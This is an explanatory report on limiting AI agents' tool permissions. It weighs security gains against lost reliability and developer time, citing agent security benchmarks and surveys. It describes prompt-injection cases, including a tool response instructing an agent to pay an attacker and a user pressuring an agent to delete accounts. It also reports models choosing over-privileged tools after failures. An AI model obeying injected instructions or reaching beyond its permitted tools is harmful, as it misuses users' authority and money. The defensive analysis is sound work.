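# Restricting the tools of AI agents: the cost in speed and reliability, which tools to restrict first, and permission rules written as code

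## What a tool permission is and how it can be narrowed

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool here means a function outside the model that reads, changes or sends something, such as a mailbox search, a database query, a command line or a payment service. A model produces only text, but tools can act on that text to delete files or move money, so whoever deploys an agent has to decide which tools it may call and what each one may access or do. A tool permission is a rule that sets one of these limits. An agent's tool scope is all the limits on it together (which tools, with which arguments, on which data, for whom, for how long).

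The idea of a permission is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read as opposed to permission to write. A developer writes a conventional program's calls in advance, whereas an agent puts its calls together while it runs, based on a plain-language request and whatever it has read since.

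### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and reply to customers. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The work then goes roughly like this:

1. The host program, which runs the model and carries messages to and from it, gives the model the customer's message and a definition of each tool: its name, a description and the arguments it takes.
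2. The model picks the order lookup and fills in the order number. Its output is a structured request, and nothing has happened outside the model yet.
3. The host runs the lookup and adds the result (one kettle, $60, delivered Tuesday) to the text the model works from.
4. The model picks the refund tool and fills in the order number and the amount.
5. The host passes the request to the payment service, the money moves, and the confirmation comes back to the model, which writes a reply.

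*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. A single request can involve 5 to 20 tool calls, according to a figure cited in *ToolMinimize* (2026), which presents a privacy filter for agents.

A permission check on the refund belongs between steps 4 and 5, because it needs the amount from the model's arguments and must run before the tool sends the money. The filter in *ToolMinimize* runs at the same point. The enforcement point is the place outside the model where a call is blocked or allowed, and a policy engine is the program that evaluates the call against the rules.

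*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists at least six places to build the check: a guard next to the model, the runtime that coordinates the agent's steps, a wrapper around a single tool, the tool server or a gateway in front of it, the sandbox or operating system, and the service that holds the resource. A check close to the model can use the task and the conversation, but a call may reach the tool by another path. A check close to the resource forms a stronger boundary, but often has little more than a credential to work with. In the shop, a guard beside the model can compare the refund with the complaint but has no record of whether a colleague refunded the same order yesterday. The payment service has that record but not the complaint. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of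 checks.

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). A separate program, the MCP server, offers the tools. The agent's side sends it a `tools/list` request and gets back the tools' names, descriptions and argument formats. When the model picks a tool, a `tools/call` request carries the name and arguments to the server, which returns the result. The specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, and it lets a server return a shorter list to a caller with fewer rights. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a call. The deployer still has to write the rule for which refunds a support agent may make, because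 the standard does not cover it.

### Mistakes and hijackings

An agent can make a harmful tool call even when nobody has attacked it. On ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) draws on, models often pick a more powerful tool than the task needs, and they do so more often after transient failures. Microsoft's advice on least privilege for agents describes a more ordinary case, in which an agent automating a repair step modifies or deletes something it should have left alone.

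In prompt injection, an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in content that it will read. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to arrange a five-day trip to Paris. The agent queries a flight-search tool that an attacker has compromised, and a note field in the tool's response instructs it to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account. An agent without defences may pay, because a model takes in instructions and data as one body of text. The agent had permission to read the response but not to take orders from it. If it pays, it is what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else.

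An agent that ignored every instruction it came across during a task would fail at much useful work. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, which is what the user would have wanted. They distinguish this from an injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but they add that an instruction's origin is hard to establish in current agents.

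Unlike written guidance to the model, a limit outside the model applies to a call whatever produced it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a user gets ordinary support, then claims a manager's verbal approval and presses the agent to delete some accounts. The researchers tried six models, ten times each. When every tool was listed and only hints in the tool descriptions restrained the models, 58.3% of the 60 trials were safe. When the session was fixed to first-line support, which made the administrator's tools unavailable, all 60 were safe. A trial counted as safe only if the agent also refused or escalated the request, so the failures are not all deletions. The researchers work for the company whose design they tested, and they used a simulated authorisation layer. The gap is still large,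 and any customer could apply the same pressure in a chat window.

### Least privilege, level by level

The usual principle for setting such limits is least privilege, under which a program or person gets only the access its task needs. Zhang and colleagues trace it to the eight design principles of Saltzer and Schroeder. Their statement of it also requires that any extra rights for a particular action be removed as soon as the action is done.

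A phone app's developer knows what the app does and can fairly easily pick its permissions before anyone installs it, but an agent gets its task at run time, as a sentence from the user. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions. By this time its context contains text from the page, which an outsider may have written, so a program that works out the new permissions from that context could be manipulated by a prompt injection. Clearing the context avoids this danger but also discards what the agent has learned.

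Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege for agents needs to be defined at five levels, and they treat time as another dimension of scope. For the shop's agent, the levels might be as follows.

| Level | What it settles | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent has at all | Order lookup, refund and reply, but no account deletion |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs this tool | A refund only after a lookup has confirmed the order |
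| Arguments | Which object, recipient, query or amount the call may name | This customer's order, up to a set sum |
| Data returned | How much of the output goes back to the model | Items and price, without the card number |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent may receive | A sub-agent that traces parcels gets the lookup and no refund tool |
| Duration | When the permission ends | When the support ticket closes |

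Surapani and colleagues point out that removing tools from an agent's inventory leaves each remaining tool with its full power. Removal also doesn't check whether the arguments of a permitted call are safe.

It is hard to set how long a permission should last, because a credential can outlive the task that justified it or expire halfway through and force a new authorisation. A call may also be proper at the first step of a job but not at the fiftieth. Microsoft advises a small baseline role, with higher privileges granted for one workflow and removed automatically when it finishes. It warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

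### The refund tool under successive limits

With full access, the shop's agent has a credential that can refund any order, in any amount, at any time. This usually does no harm, but the model may turn $60.00 into $6,000, pick the order of another customer with the same surname, or repeat a refund after a time-out even though the first attempt went through. A customer can also claim in the ticket that the manager has approved a $1,200 refund.

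A cap on the amount deals with the crudest of these. Stettler and colleagues' simulated layer refuses any refund above $500. The same cap in the shop would stop the $6,000 slip but still let the agent refund $499 on a $60 kettle, so the shop adds a second rule that no refund may exceed what the customer paid for the order.

The permission can also be limited by customer, so that the order must belong to the person whose ticket is open. If the model fills in the customer number, however, an injected instruction can change both that number and the order number, and the check will still pass. *ToolFence* (2026) addresses this by sorting a call's arguments by source. Some values come from the user's authenticated request, some come from a named field in the result of an earlier tool call, and the model may choose the rest freely as long as they carry no authority. For a tool that sends money,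 both the recipient and the amount must match the user's request.

That arrangement suits a person paying from their own account. It suits the shop less well, because the shop's user is the customer asking for money, and an amount copied from the request would be whatever the customer typed. The shop would instead take the customer number from its ticketing system and the maximum amount from the order record, leaving the model little to choose beyond the wording of the note.

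Checking the order's status catches a different error. If the tool accepts only orders that have been delivered or sent back and have not been refunded, it rejects a duplicate refund request after the time-out.

The last limit covers the session. A customer with three $400 orders can still collect $1,200 in three calls, each under the cap. To prevent this, the shop sets a total limit of $500 per ticket, which requires a record of earlier calls. MCP no longer provides one, because its July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that has to connect one call with the next now issues an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The shop would do better to keep the running total itself, under the ticket number, since an agent that could get a new identifier could then refund another $500.

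Together, these restrictions limit the loss on any one ticket to $500, but they don't limit the total loss in a day. An error in how the agent reads currencies, for example, would repeat on every ticket, and only a check on the daily total would catch it.

### Hiding, forbidding, asking and isolating

"Restricting" a tool can mean any of four things, and the differences matter once something goes wrong.

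Hiding a tool removes it from the list that the model receives. A long list takes up context and makes selection harder, as Stettler and colleagues note. A model is also less likely to call a tool by mistake if it has never seen that tool. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) goes further and treats the visible tool set as the agent's standing authority, but this holds only if something also refuses calls to unlisted tools. GitHub's *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026), a security advisory from May 2026, concerns an MCP server for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The server's settings were supposed to restrict agents to, for example, read-only tools. They removed the other tools from the `tools/list` response but did not block calls to them through `tools/call`, so any client with the name of a hidden tool could run it, and an injected instruction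 can contain that name. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 ("High"), and the developers fixed it in version 3.6.0.

Forbidding a call means that the enforcement point refuses it, whether or not the tool appears on the list. In the strict form, default-deny, every call fails unless a rule allows it. The deployer then has to list what the agent needs, which is usually easier than listing everything it might do wrong, but the agent is refused anything it needs that the deployer forgot to list.

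Asking holds the call until a person allows or refuses it. In the shop, this would suit a refund above $500, which the agent could prepare and a human colleague could release. Surapani and colleagues think an approval prompt should show the operation, its arguments and the content that influenced it, rather than only ask "Allow this action?". It should also let the person narrow or edit the call, as well as refuse it. They want prompts to be rare, because people who see too many start to approve them mechanically.

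Isolating a tool limits the files, network connections and processes available on the machine where it runs. Such a sandbox can stop a command that would erase the disk, but it can't determine whether an email or a file transfer fits what the user asked for. Isolation does almost nothing for the refund agent, because the damage happens at the payment service. With a working credential and a permitted connection, a sandboxed agent can still refund every order the shop has taken. Isolation is much more useful for an agent that writes and runs code, where it may be the most valuable of the four.

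### What a limit costs

Each limit prevents some harm, but it also blocks some legitimate work and takes effort to set and maintain. The shop's $500 cap blocks the owner of a broken $620 washing machine. The customer check blocks someone who received the kettle as a gift. The status rule blocks anyone whose parcel was lost in transit, because the order never reaches "delivered". These are wrongful denials, meaning refusals of calls that the task legitimately needed. To reduce them, the shop has to write exceptions, test them, and update them as its products and procedures change.

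Researchers accept in principle that restricting an agent's tools has costs. Christodorescu and colleagues describe choosing a policy as a trade-off between granting access to improve task performance and restricting it to enforce least privilege. Zhang and colleagues warn that people decline to adopt very burdensome controls or switch them off. Surapani and colleagues want least-privilege mechanisms judged by wrongful denials, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent, and they report that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

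The staff time the cap requires is easy to estimate. If the shop makes 1,000 refunds a month and 2% of them exceed $500, the cap sends 20 cases to a person, which takes a little over three hours at ten minutes each. The harm the cap could prevent is much harder to estimate, since it depends on errors the agent has not yet made and on whether anyone attacks the agent.

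## What tighter permissions do to agent reliability

An agent is reliable if it completes legitimate tasks correctly every time it attempts them. An agent that completes a task nine times in ten has only a 59% chance of completing it five times in a row. Most benchmarks report a simpler figure, the average share of tasks completed, and so does nearly all the evidence on tool permissions.

Tighter permissions can raise or lower an agent's reliability. If the shop removes tools that its support agent never needs, the model has fewer wrong tools to pick from. But the $500 refund cap stops the agent from helping the owner of the broken $620 washing machine. A second attempt often works when the model itself made the mistake, because its mistakes vary from run to run, but a rule that wrongly refuses a call will refuse it every time.

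### Showing the model fewer tools

Some of the best evidence that fewer tools help comes from Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. In the VS Code editor, Copilot had about 40 built-in tools, and MCP servers could bring the total into the hundreds. GitHub used usage statistics and performance data to choose 13 core tools, mainly for reading and editing files, searching, and running terminal commands. It sorted the other built-in tools into four groups that the model can open when it needs them.

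On coding benchmarks including SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Verified, the smaller tool set raised success rates by 2 to 5 percentage points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a live test with users, responses finished about 400 milliseconds sooner on average. With the full set, the agent had tended to ignore explicit instructions, use tools incorrectly and call tools the task didn't need. GitHub gives no sample sizes or error margins, and newer models have since superseded both models, so it is hard to say how much of the gain would remain today.

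The amount of text is probably part of the explanation. A host program traditionally sends the model every tool's definition with each request. In *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025) logged the traffic of Cline, an open-source coding agent, and found that prompt size grows roughly linearly with the number of enabled tools. Cline and its rival Cursor capped that number at 40 to avoid filling the model's context. The experiments ended in May 2025, and some hosts have since stopped sending every definition up front.

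*Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) describes a method called tool search, in which the model at first sees only short descriptions of most tools and loads a tool's full definition after searching for it. A small set of tools for common actions stays loaded. In a four-day experiment with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the median turn used roughly 9 to 10% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and finished about 5% sooner. In a seven-day experiment with Anthropic's models, the median user's token use over a whole session fell by about 18%.

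Those are savings in money and time, and there is less evidence on correctness. Copilot's developers later moved the search onto the user's side and had it match tools by meaning instead of by the words in their names and descriptions. The user error rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then fell by 4.01% in relative terms. Caldwell and U don't define this error rate, and they report the change for only one model. Copilot was already deferring tool definitions before the change, so the drop reflects a better search.

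Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a long tool list more directly in *OSWorld-MCP*. Their agents operate a desktop computer, and at each step they can either click and type or call one of 158 tools for seven applications. A retrieval step normally shows the model only the tools for the application it is using. When the researchers removed that step and showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. The model also became less likely to use tools. On tasks where a tool would have helped, the share it completed with one fell from 20.4% to 12.4%.

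The size of this effect is uncertain. When Jia and colleagues shuffled the order of the tool descriptions, which seems irrelevant, the same model's score rose from 20.5% to 22.7%. A five-point drop is therefore suggestive but not overwhelming evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also well behind current models, which may cope better with long lists of tools.

Removing too many tools can hurt an agent more than listing too many. On the same benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 20.5% of the tasks with a relevant selection of tools, 15.5% with all of them listed, and 7.4% with none, when it could only click and type. OpenAI's o3 showed a similar gain from tools, from 8.3% to 20.4%, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which was already better at clicking and typing, rose only from 30.2% to 35.3%.

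### Hidden tools are still available

None of these experiments shows that a tool can be forbidden without harm. Copilot's model can still open a group or search for a missing tool, and in OSWorld-MCP the selection of tools depends on the application in use. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* describes tool search as a way to keep many tools available while sending the model fewer unnecessary definitions. Removing the same 27 tools from Copilot outright would also shorten the prompt, but Copilot could no longer do any task that needed one of them.

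Even hiding tools can make an agent less reliable when the model has to search for the one it needs. In GitHub's example, a user wants the agent to fix a bug and merge the fix into a development branch. The model would often open the search tools, then the documentation tools, then the local Git tools, before it found the merge tool in another group. Each wrong guess adds a round trip and gives the operation another chance to fail. To reduce these wrong guesses, GitHub compared the request with the tool descriptions in advance and opened the most likely matches. On its benchmarks, the needed tool was then already visible to the model 94.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the default list.

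### Measuring the cost of forbidding

To measure how restrictions affect an agent's reliability, researchers need tasks that the agent can attempt with and without the restrictions, and with and without an attacker. They often use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, all filled with invented data such as emails, transactions and bookings. Its 97 ordinary tasks include paying the bill described in a particular file.

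AgentDojo also gives each environment a set of attacker's goals and pairs every ordinary task with every goal. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 attacked cases, and the four environments together have 629. The attacker's instruction is placed in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Program code checks the agent's answer and the state of the environment to decide whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. AgentDojo doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

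The benchmark produces three figures. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets what they wanted. An agent with no tools would have an attack success rate of zero but would be almost useless, so the attack success rate means little without the utility figures.

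Wrongful denials lower benign utility, but a defence can also lower it by withholding information or confusing the model, without refusing any calls. To interpret the score, readers therefore need the same model's score without the defence and, ideally, an account of the tasks that failed.

### One blocked payment

Kodathala (2026) provides such an account on a very small scale in *aiAuthZ*. His system is a gateway on a separate machine that checks who sent a request and whether that person may make the proposed call. For the test on AgentDojo's bank, its main rule let the agent send money only to payees on an allowlist. He ran two models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 20 pairs of user task and attack per condition. Newer versions of both models have since appeared.

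Without any defence, both models completed 100% of the ordinary tasks. With the gateway, both completed 80%, because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. One failure lowered the completion rate by 20 percentage points, so there were only about five ordinary tasks. This failure would be much more common for someone who pays a different tradesman every week than for a shop with few new suppliers. The allowlist did cause the failure, but the 20-point drop is a poor estimate of how much an allowlist usually reduces reliability.

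The number is also weak evidence because the same drop appeared with a defence that doesn't forbid any tool calls. When Kodathala tested spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model treats it as data, Fable 5's score on the ordinary tasks also fell from 100% to 80%. With only about five tasks, one unlucky run can lower the score as much as a serious loss of reliability would.

The gateway showed little benefit in this test to offset the lost utility. No attack succeeded against either model, even without a defence. The gateway did block all seven calls that the agents attempted on the attacker's behalf, including payments and two password changes. But Gemini 3 Flash's utility under attack fell from 60% to 40% with the gateway, and Fable 5 completed none of the user's tasks under attack with or without it. Kodathala describes the gateway as a net loss of utility where the undefended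 attack success rate was already zero.

A rule that uses more information can avoid some wrongful denials. Kodathala points out that a rule based only on the action must either allow a command from both a machine's owner and a stranger or refuse it from both, and refusing it blocks the owner's legitimate work. A gateway that also verifies the sender can refuse only the stranger. The payee rule could be refined similarly, for example by holding a first payment for the user's approval instead of refusing it. That would keep the task from failing, but someone would have to answer the prompt.

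### Nine tasks out of 97

Ma and Schmid (2026) ran a larger comparison in *SecureClaw*, covering all 97 ordinary tasks and all 629 attacked cases. SecureClaw limits both what the agent can do and what it can see. When the agent reads an invoice, for instance, a gateway keeps the original and gives the model a reference number with a short summary. If the agent tries to send the invoice, a policy engine checks the complete request, and a separate program carries out the request only if it exactly matches what the policy engine approved.

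Ma and Schmid compared SecureClaw with an undefended agent and three other defences. IPIGuard and DRIFT work inside the agent's program, where they isolate suspicious instructions or constrain the sequence of tools. Faramesh checks proposed actions but leaves the data visible to the model. All the runs used GPT-4o mini, a small, long-outdated model from 2024.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
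|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.10% | 31.48% | 47.22% |
| IPIGuard | 64.95% | 15.26% | 51.99% |
| DRIFT | 59.79% | 2.38% | 52.78% |
| Faramesh | 60.82% | 22.89% | 47.69% |
| SecureClaw | 60.82% | 0.64% | 56.60% |

The undefended agent completed 68 of the 97 tasks and SecureClaw completed 59. That difference is modest given how much results vary between runs. When Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw three times on the 105 attacked Slack cases, the share of user tasks completed ranged from 48.6% to 57.1%. Still, all four defences completed 5 to 10 fewer tasks than the undefended agent, which makes the loss harder to dismiss as noise.

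It is less clear how much of SecureClaw's loss comes from refused calls. Its summaries keep at most eight fields or items from each container and cut text fields at 512 characters, so the agent may sometimes have lacked a detail it needed. Faramesh withholds nothing from the model, yet it completed the same 59 tasks. This suggests that control over actions can by itself cause a loss of about that size, though Ma and Schmid supplied the policies that Faramesh enforced, and different ones might have done better. A deployer can also lose tasks and get rather little protection in return, since 22.89% of the attacks still succeeded against Faramesh.

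Under attack, the effect on reliability reverses. The undefended agent completed 47.22% of the users' tasks and SecureClaw completed 56.60%, presumably because an agent that can't carry out the attacker's instruction is more likely to return to the user's. So whether the restriction makes the agent more reliable overall depends on how often it is attacked.

SecureClaw would raise the number of completed tasks only if more than about half of all tasks came with an attack, which must be very rare in practice. If *p* is the share of tasks with an attack in them, the undefended agent completes 70.10(1 − *p*) + 47.22*p* per cent of its tasks and the defended one completes 60.82(1 − *p*) + 56.60*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.5. This figure is approximate because the attacked cases repeat some tasks more than others, but only a large error would change the conclusion. On these numbers,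 the argument for the restriction has to rest on the harm it prevents by cutting successful attacks from 198 to 4.

The rules allowed the calls behind the four remaining failures. In three, the attacker had chosen the target of a permitted type of action, and in the fourth the agent made a permitted change to the wrong object. Ma and Schmid think rules that specify people, objects and stages of a task more precisely would address these failures and recover some of the lost ordinary tasks. If they are right, coarse rules cause part of the trade-off between security and reliability, and a deployer can reduce it by writing more precise ones.

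### Narrowing access step by step

Choosing an agent's tools separately for each task is one way to set finer limits. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version, called a tool filter, in AgentDojo. The model reads the user's request and picks the tools it will need before it sees any outside data. To summarize emails, for example, it keeps the tool for reading email but not the one for sending it. With GPT-4o, the filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 50.01% to 56.28%.

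The filter works well when the user's task only involves reading and the attacker needs to send or change something. It can't stop an attack that needs only the tools required for the user's task, which is the situation in 17% of AgentDojo's attacked cases. The filter also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need because the result of one call determines what it has to do next, as when a user asks it to "deal with whatever is in this email". The agent would then lack a tool it needs, and the task would fail even without an attacker.

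Other researchers have tried to narrow access as the task proceeds. *AgenTRIM* (2026) filters the tools again at each step, so the agent has only those it needs for that step, and checks each call before it runs. *PAuth* (2026) limits permission to single operations. A request to transfer $100 to Bob authorises only that transfer, whereas an ordinary permission would cover the transfer tool in general. If the amount or the recipient depends on an earlier result, the service checks that the value came from that result.

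Both designs avoid the need to guess every tool at the start, but some component has to work out what each step or request requires. If it interprets the request too narrowly, the agent is wrongly denied permission halfway through a job, possibly after it has already changed something. For example, the support agent might cancel a customer's order and then have no permission to issue the refund.

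### When the agent reaches for a stronger tool

Careful limits would matter less if models used powerful tools only when they needed them. ToolPrivBench tests this with 544 scenarios in which a weaker tool is enough for the task. Across the eleven models tested, the rate of using a more powerful tool than necessary ranged from under 10% to 64.9%. A deployer can't assume that because one model chooses tools well, the next one will too.

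The models' tendency to pick stronger tools after temporary failures also affects how reliable they appear. Suppose the shop's order lookup times out and the agent also has a general database tool. The right response is to wait and try the lookup again. An agent that switches to the database may well finish the task, and a benchmark that measures only task completion would count that as a success, but the agent is now using a tool that can change every order in the shop. If the shop forbids the database tool, the agent has to retry or give up. Measured reliability may then fall at first, because the agent can no longer complete tasks by switching to the database.

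The October 2026 paper *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* examines a milder remedy, labeling tools with the privilege they carry. Labels can't cause wrongful denials because they don't block any calls, but they leave the choice with the model. In the account-deletion trials by Stettler and colleagues, hints in the tool descriptions often failed to restrain the models. Labels may help reduce careless choices, but a tool that could do serious damage also needs a limit outside the model.

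### How rare refusals add up

A rule that is wrong only occasionally can still spoil a large share of long tasks. If each tool call has a probability *f* of meeting a wrongful denial, and a run consists of *n* calls, the probability that the run meets at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The chance that one call gets through is 1 − *f*, and the chance that all *n* do is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* at 1% and 50 calls, the chance that at least one doesn't get through is about 39%. The table gives other values.

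| Wrongful denials per call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

A team that tests its rules on short tasks can easily miss how often they interrupt long ones. If the rules wrongly deny 1% of calls, a refund that takes five calls will be interrupted about one time in twenty, which may look acceptable. The same rules would interrupt well over a third of the runs in a 50-call job, such as reconciling a month of payments. To keep 95% of those longer runs free of wrongful denials, the team would have to cut the rate to about one call in a thousand.

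The formula assumes that each call is denied independently of the others, but real denials probably cluster. The payee allowlist, for example, affects every first payment to a new supplier but no payments to regular ones. If denials cluster, fewer runs will include one than the formula predicts, but the same users or kinds of task will have them repeatedly. A low average can therefore hide a job that the agent can never do, so it makes sense to count wrongful denials by type of task as well as overall.

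### Helping the agent recover

An agent can still finish a task after a wrongful denial if it finds a permitted alternative. If it does so for four denials out of five, the effective rate of wrongful denials in the example falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the share of 50-call runs that fail falls from about 39% to under 10%. How often an agent recovers depends a good deal on the information in the refusal.

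The worst way to refuse a tool call is with an error that looks like a temporary fault. The agent may repeat a call that can never succeed, or switch to a more powerful tool, as models tested on ToolPrivBench do after transient failures. Ding and colleagues describe how failed calls can become loops in which the host resends the history and instructions after each failure, and the prompt grows until it exceeds the model's limit. They recommend detecting such loops automatically and stopping or restarting the task.

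Kodathala's gateway returns every refusal as an error, so that the host can't mistake it for a result, and attaches a short reason, for example that the caller's role isn't on the list of roles allowed to use the tool. The agent can tell from the reason that a retry is pointless, but not what it could do instead.

When SecureClaw refuses a call, it picks a reply from a fixed set of templates that give the general type of action, a reason code and some safe next steps. If the agent isn't allowed to send a message, for instance, the next steps might be to save a draft and request approval. Because the wording is fixed, the reply can't leak protected data to an agent that may be under an attacker's influence.

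Ma and Schmid measured the benefit of the suggestions by testing the agent with and without them. On 50 tasks from Agent Security Bench, a collection of prompt-injection attacks, the agent completed 70% without the suggestions and 86% with them. On 30 tasks from AgentLeak, which tests for leaks of private data, completion rose from 40% to 66.7%, but the agent needed about one extra tool turn for every three tasks. No attack succeeded with or without the suggestions.

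These samples are small, and the Agent Security Bench tasks all contain attacks. The results mostly show that an agent can return to the user's task after a correct refusal. Recovering from a wrongful denial is harder because the blocked call was part of the task, so the agent needs another permitted way to complete it. For the broken washing machine, a useful reply would direct the agent to the approval process for large refunds. The shop has to set up that process and have someone available to release the money.

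## What tighter permissions cost developers

Tighter permissions take up developers' time. Developers wait while the agent stops for approval, configure access whenever it needs a new capability, work out why calls failed, and wait for another team when they can't grant access themselves. Suppose a developer at the online shop asks a coding agent to fix the refund tool. The agent stops to ask before it runs the tests, and it can't download a library until someone allows the connection. One command then fails with an unexplained error, and the team that owns the test database handles access requests only once a week.

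Researchers have measured the first of these costs much better than the other three.

### Waiting for approvals

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) has the best independent timing data. In the study, 113 people supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on approvals, or about eight seconds per prompt. In a second group, a model approved eight of the actions and left the other ten to the participant, who spent an average of 120 seconds on them. Removing 44% of the prompts saved only about 16% of the time, presumably because the remaining prompts needed more thought.

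A third group set standing rules before the day began, one for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They answered about 11 prompts each and spent 129 seconds in total, including the time to set the rules. The difference from the first group could easily be due to chance.

Yan excluded people who work in the software industry, and the prompts described each action in plain language, whereas a coding agent often shows a raw command. Still, at eight seconds each, deciding on 200 prompts would take about 27 minutes, not counting delays and interruptions. If a prompt appears just after the developer has gone to lunch, the agent may sit idle for an hour. A developer who stops other work to answer a prompt also needs time to get back into it.

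Some developers complain that approval requests interrupt them. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee felt that approvals defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another called reading and answering each request exhausting.

In a survey of 203 developers (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*), 83% agreed that coding agents reduce their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Much of that strain comes from reviewing unfamiliar code, and tighter or looser permissions would hardly change it. Both surveys relied on volunteers' self-reports, so they are decent evidence that supervision is tiring but don't measure how many hours approvals take.

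### Configuration, failed calls and access requests

Even a permission file that looks simple can take some thought to write. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) prints one for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The file is meant to let the agent edit files and run scripts without approval but keep it off the web. Five rules allow tools, including any shell command. Eleven more block the agent from searching the web, fetching pages, using three download commands, reading files that may hold keys or passwords, and changing two shell start-up files. The file also turns on a sandbox, which probably has to provide most of the protection, because nobody can list every program that might reach the web.

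If the project later needs one public dataset, someone has to give the agent access to that dataset but not to the rest of the web. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes how users who build their own agents have to configure each connected application by hand, and often give the agent far more access than it needs because that is easier. The paper doesn't report how long the configuration takes. Yan's timings include some set-up, but only for four broad rules and for people who don't write software.

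Failed calls can be slow to diagnose because several layers can block the same call. If the shop's coding agent can't reach the test database, the cause may be its own settings, the sandbox, the tool server or the database, and the developer may have to check all four before finding that a credential has expired. A log would shorten the search, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing agent actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs.

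Correct refusals can also confuse developers. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. Neither survey measured how long developers spend resolving such confusion.

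None of these studies gives a figure for time spent waiting on another team. The delay depends heavily on whether the developer can predict what access a job will need. If a job needs access to six systems and each request takes two days, a developer who files all six requests at once waits two days, but one who discovers each need only after the previous request is granted waits twelve. Agents make the longer wait more likely because they choose their tools as they go.

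A developer who is tired of waiting for permission may lend the agent their own account, which can usually do much more than the task requires. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said he would not want to lend an agent his account, according to MeriTalk (2026). He also doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. An official from Customs and Border Protection disagreed, saying a person must always be involved. Surapani and colleagues want permission systems judged by how well they work with an organisation's existing identity and access management, which could shorten the waits.

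### How friction loosens permissions

When permissions become too annoying, developers often loosen them. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer would also approve 97. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands but suspects that many users approve them by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. That comparison is only suggestive, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

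Users' settings are harder to explain away:

- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, as of June 2026. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.
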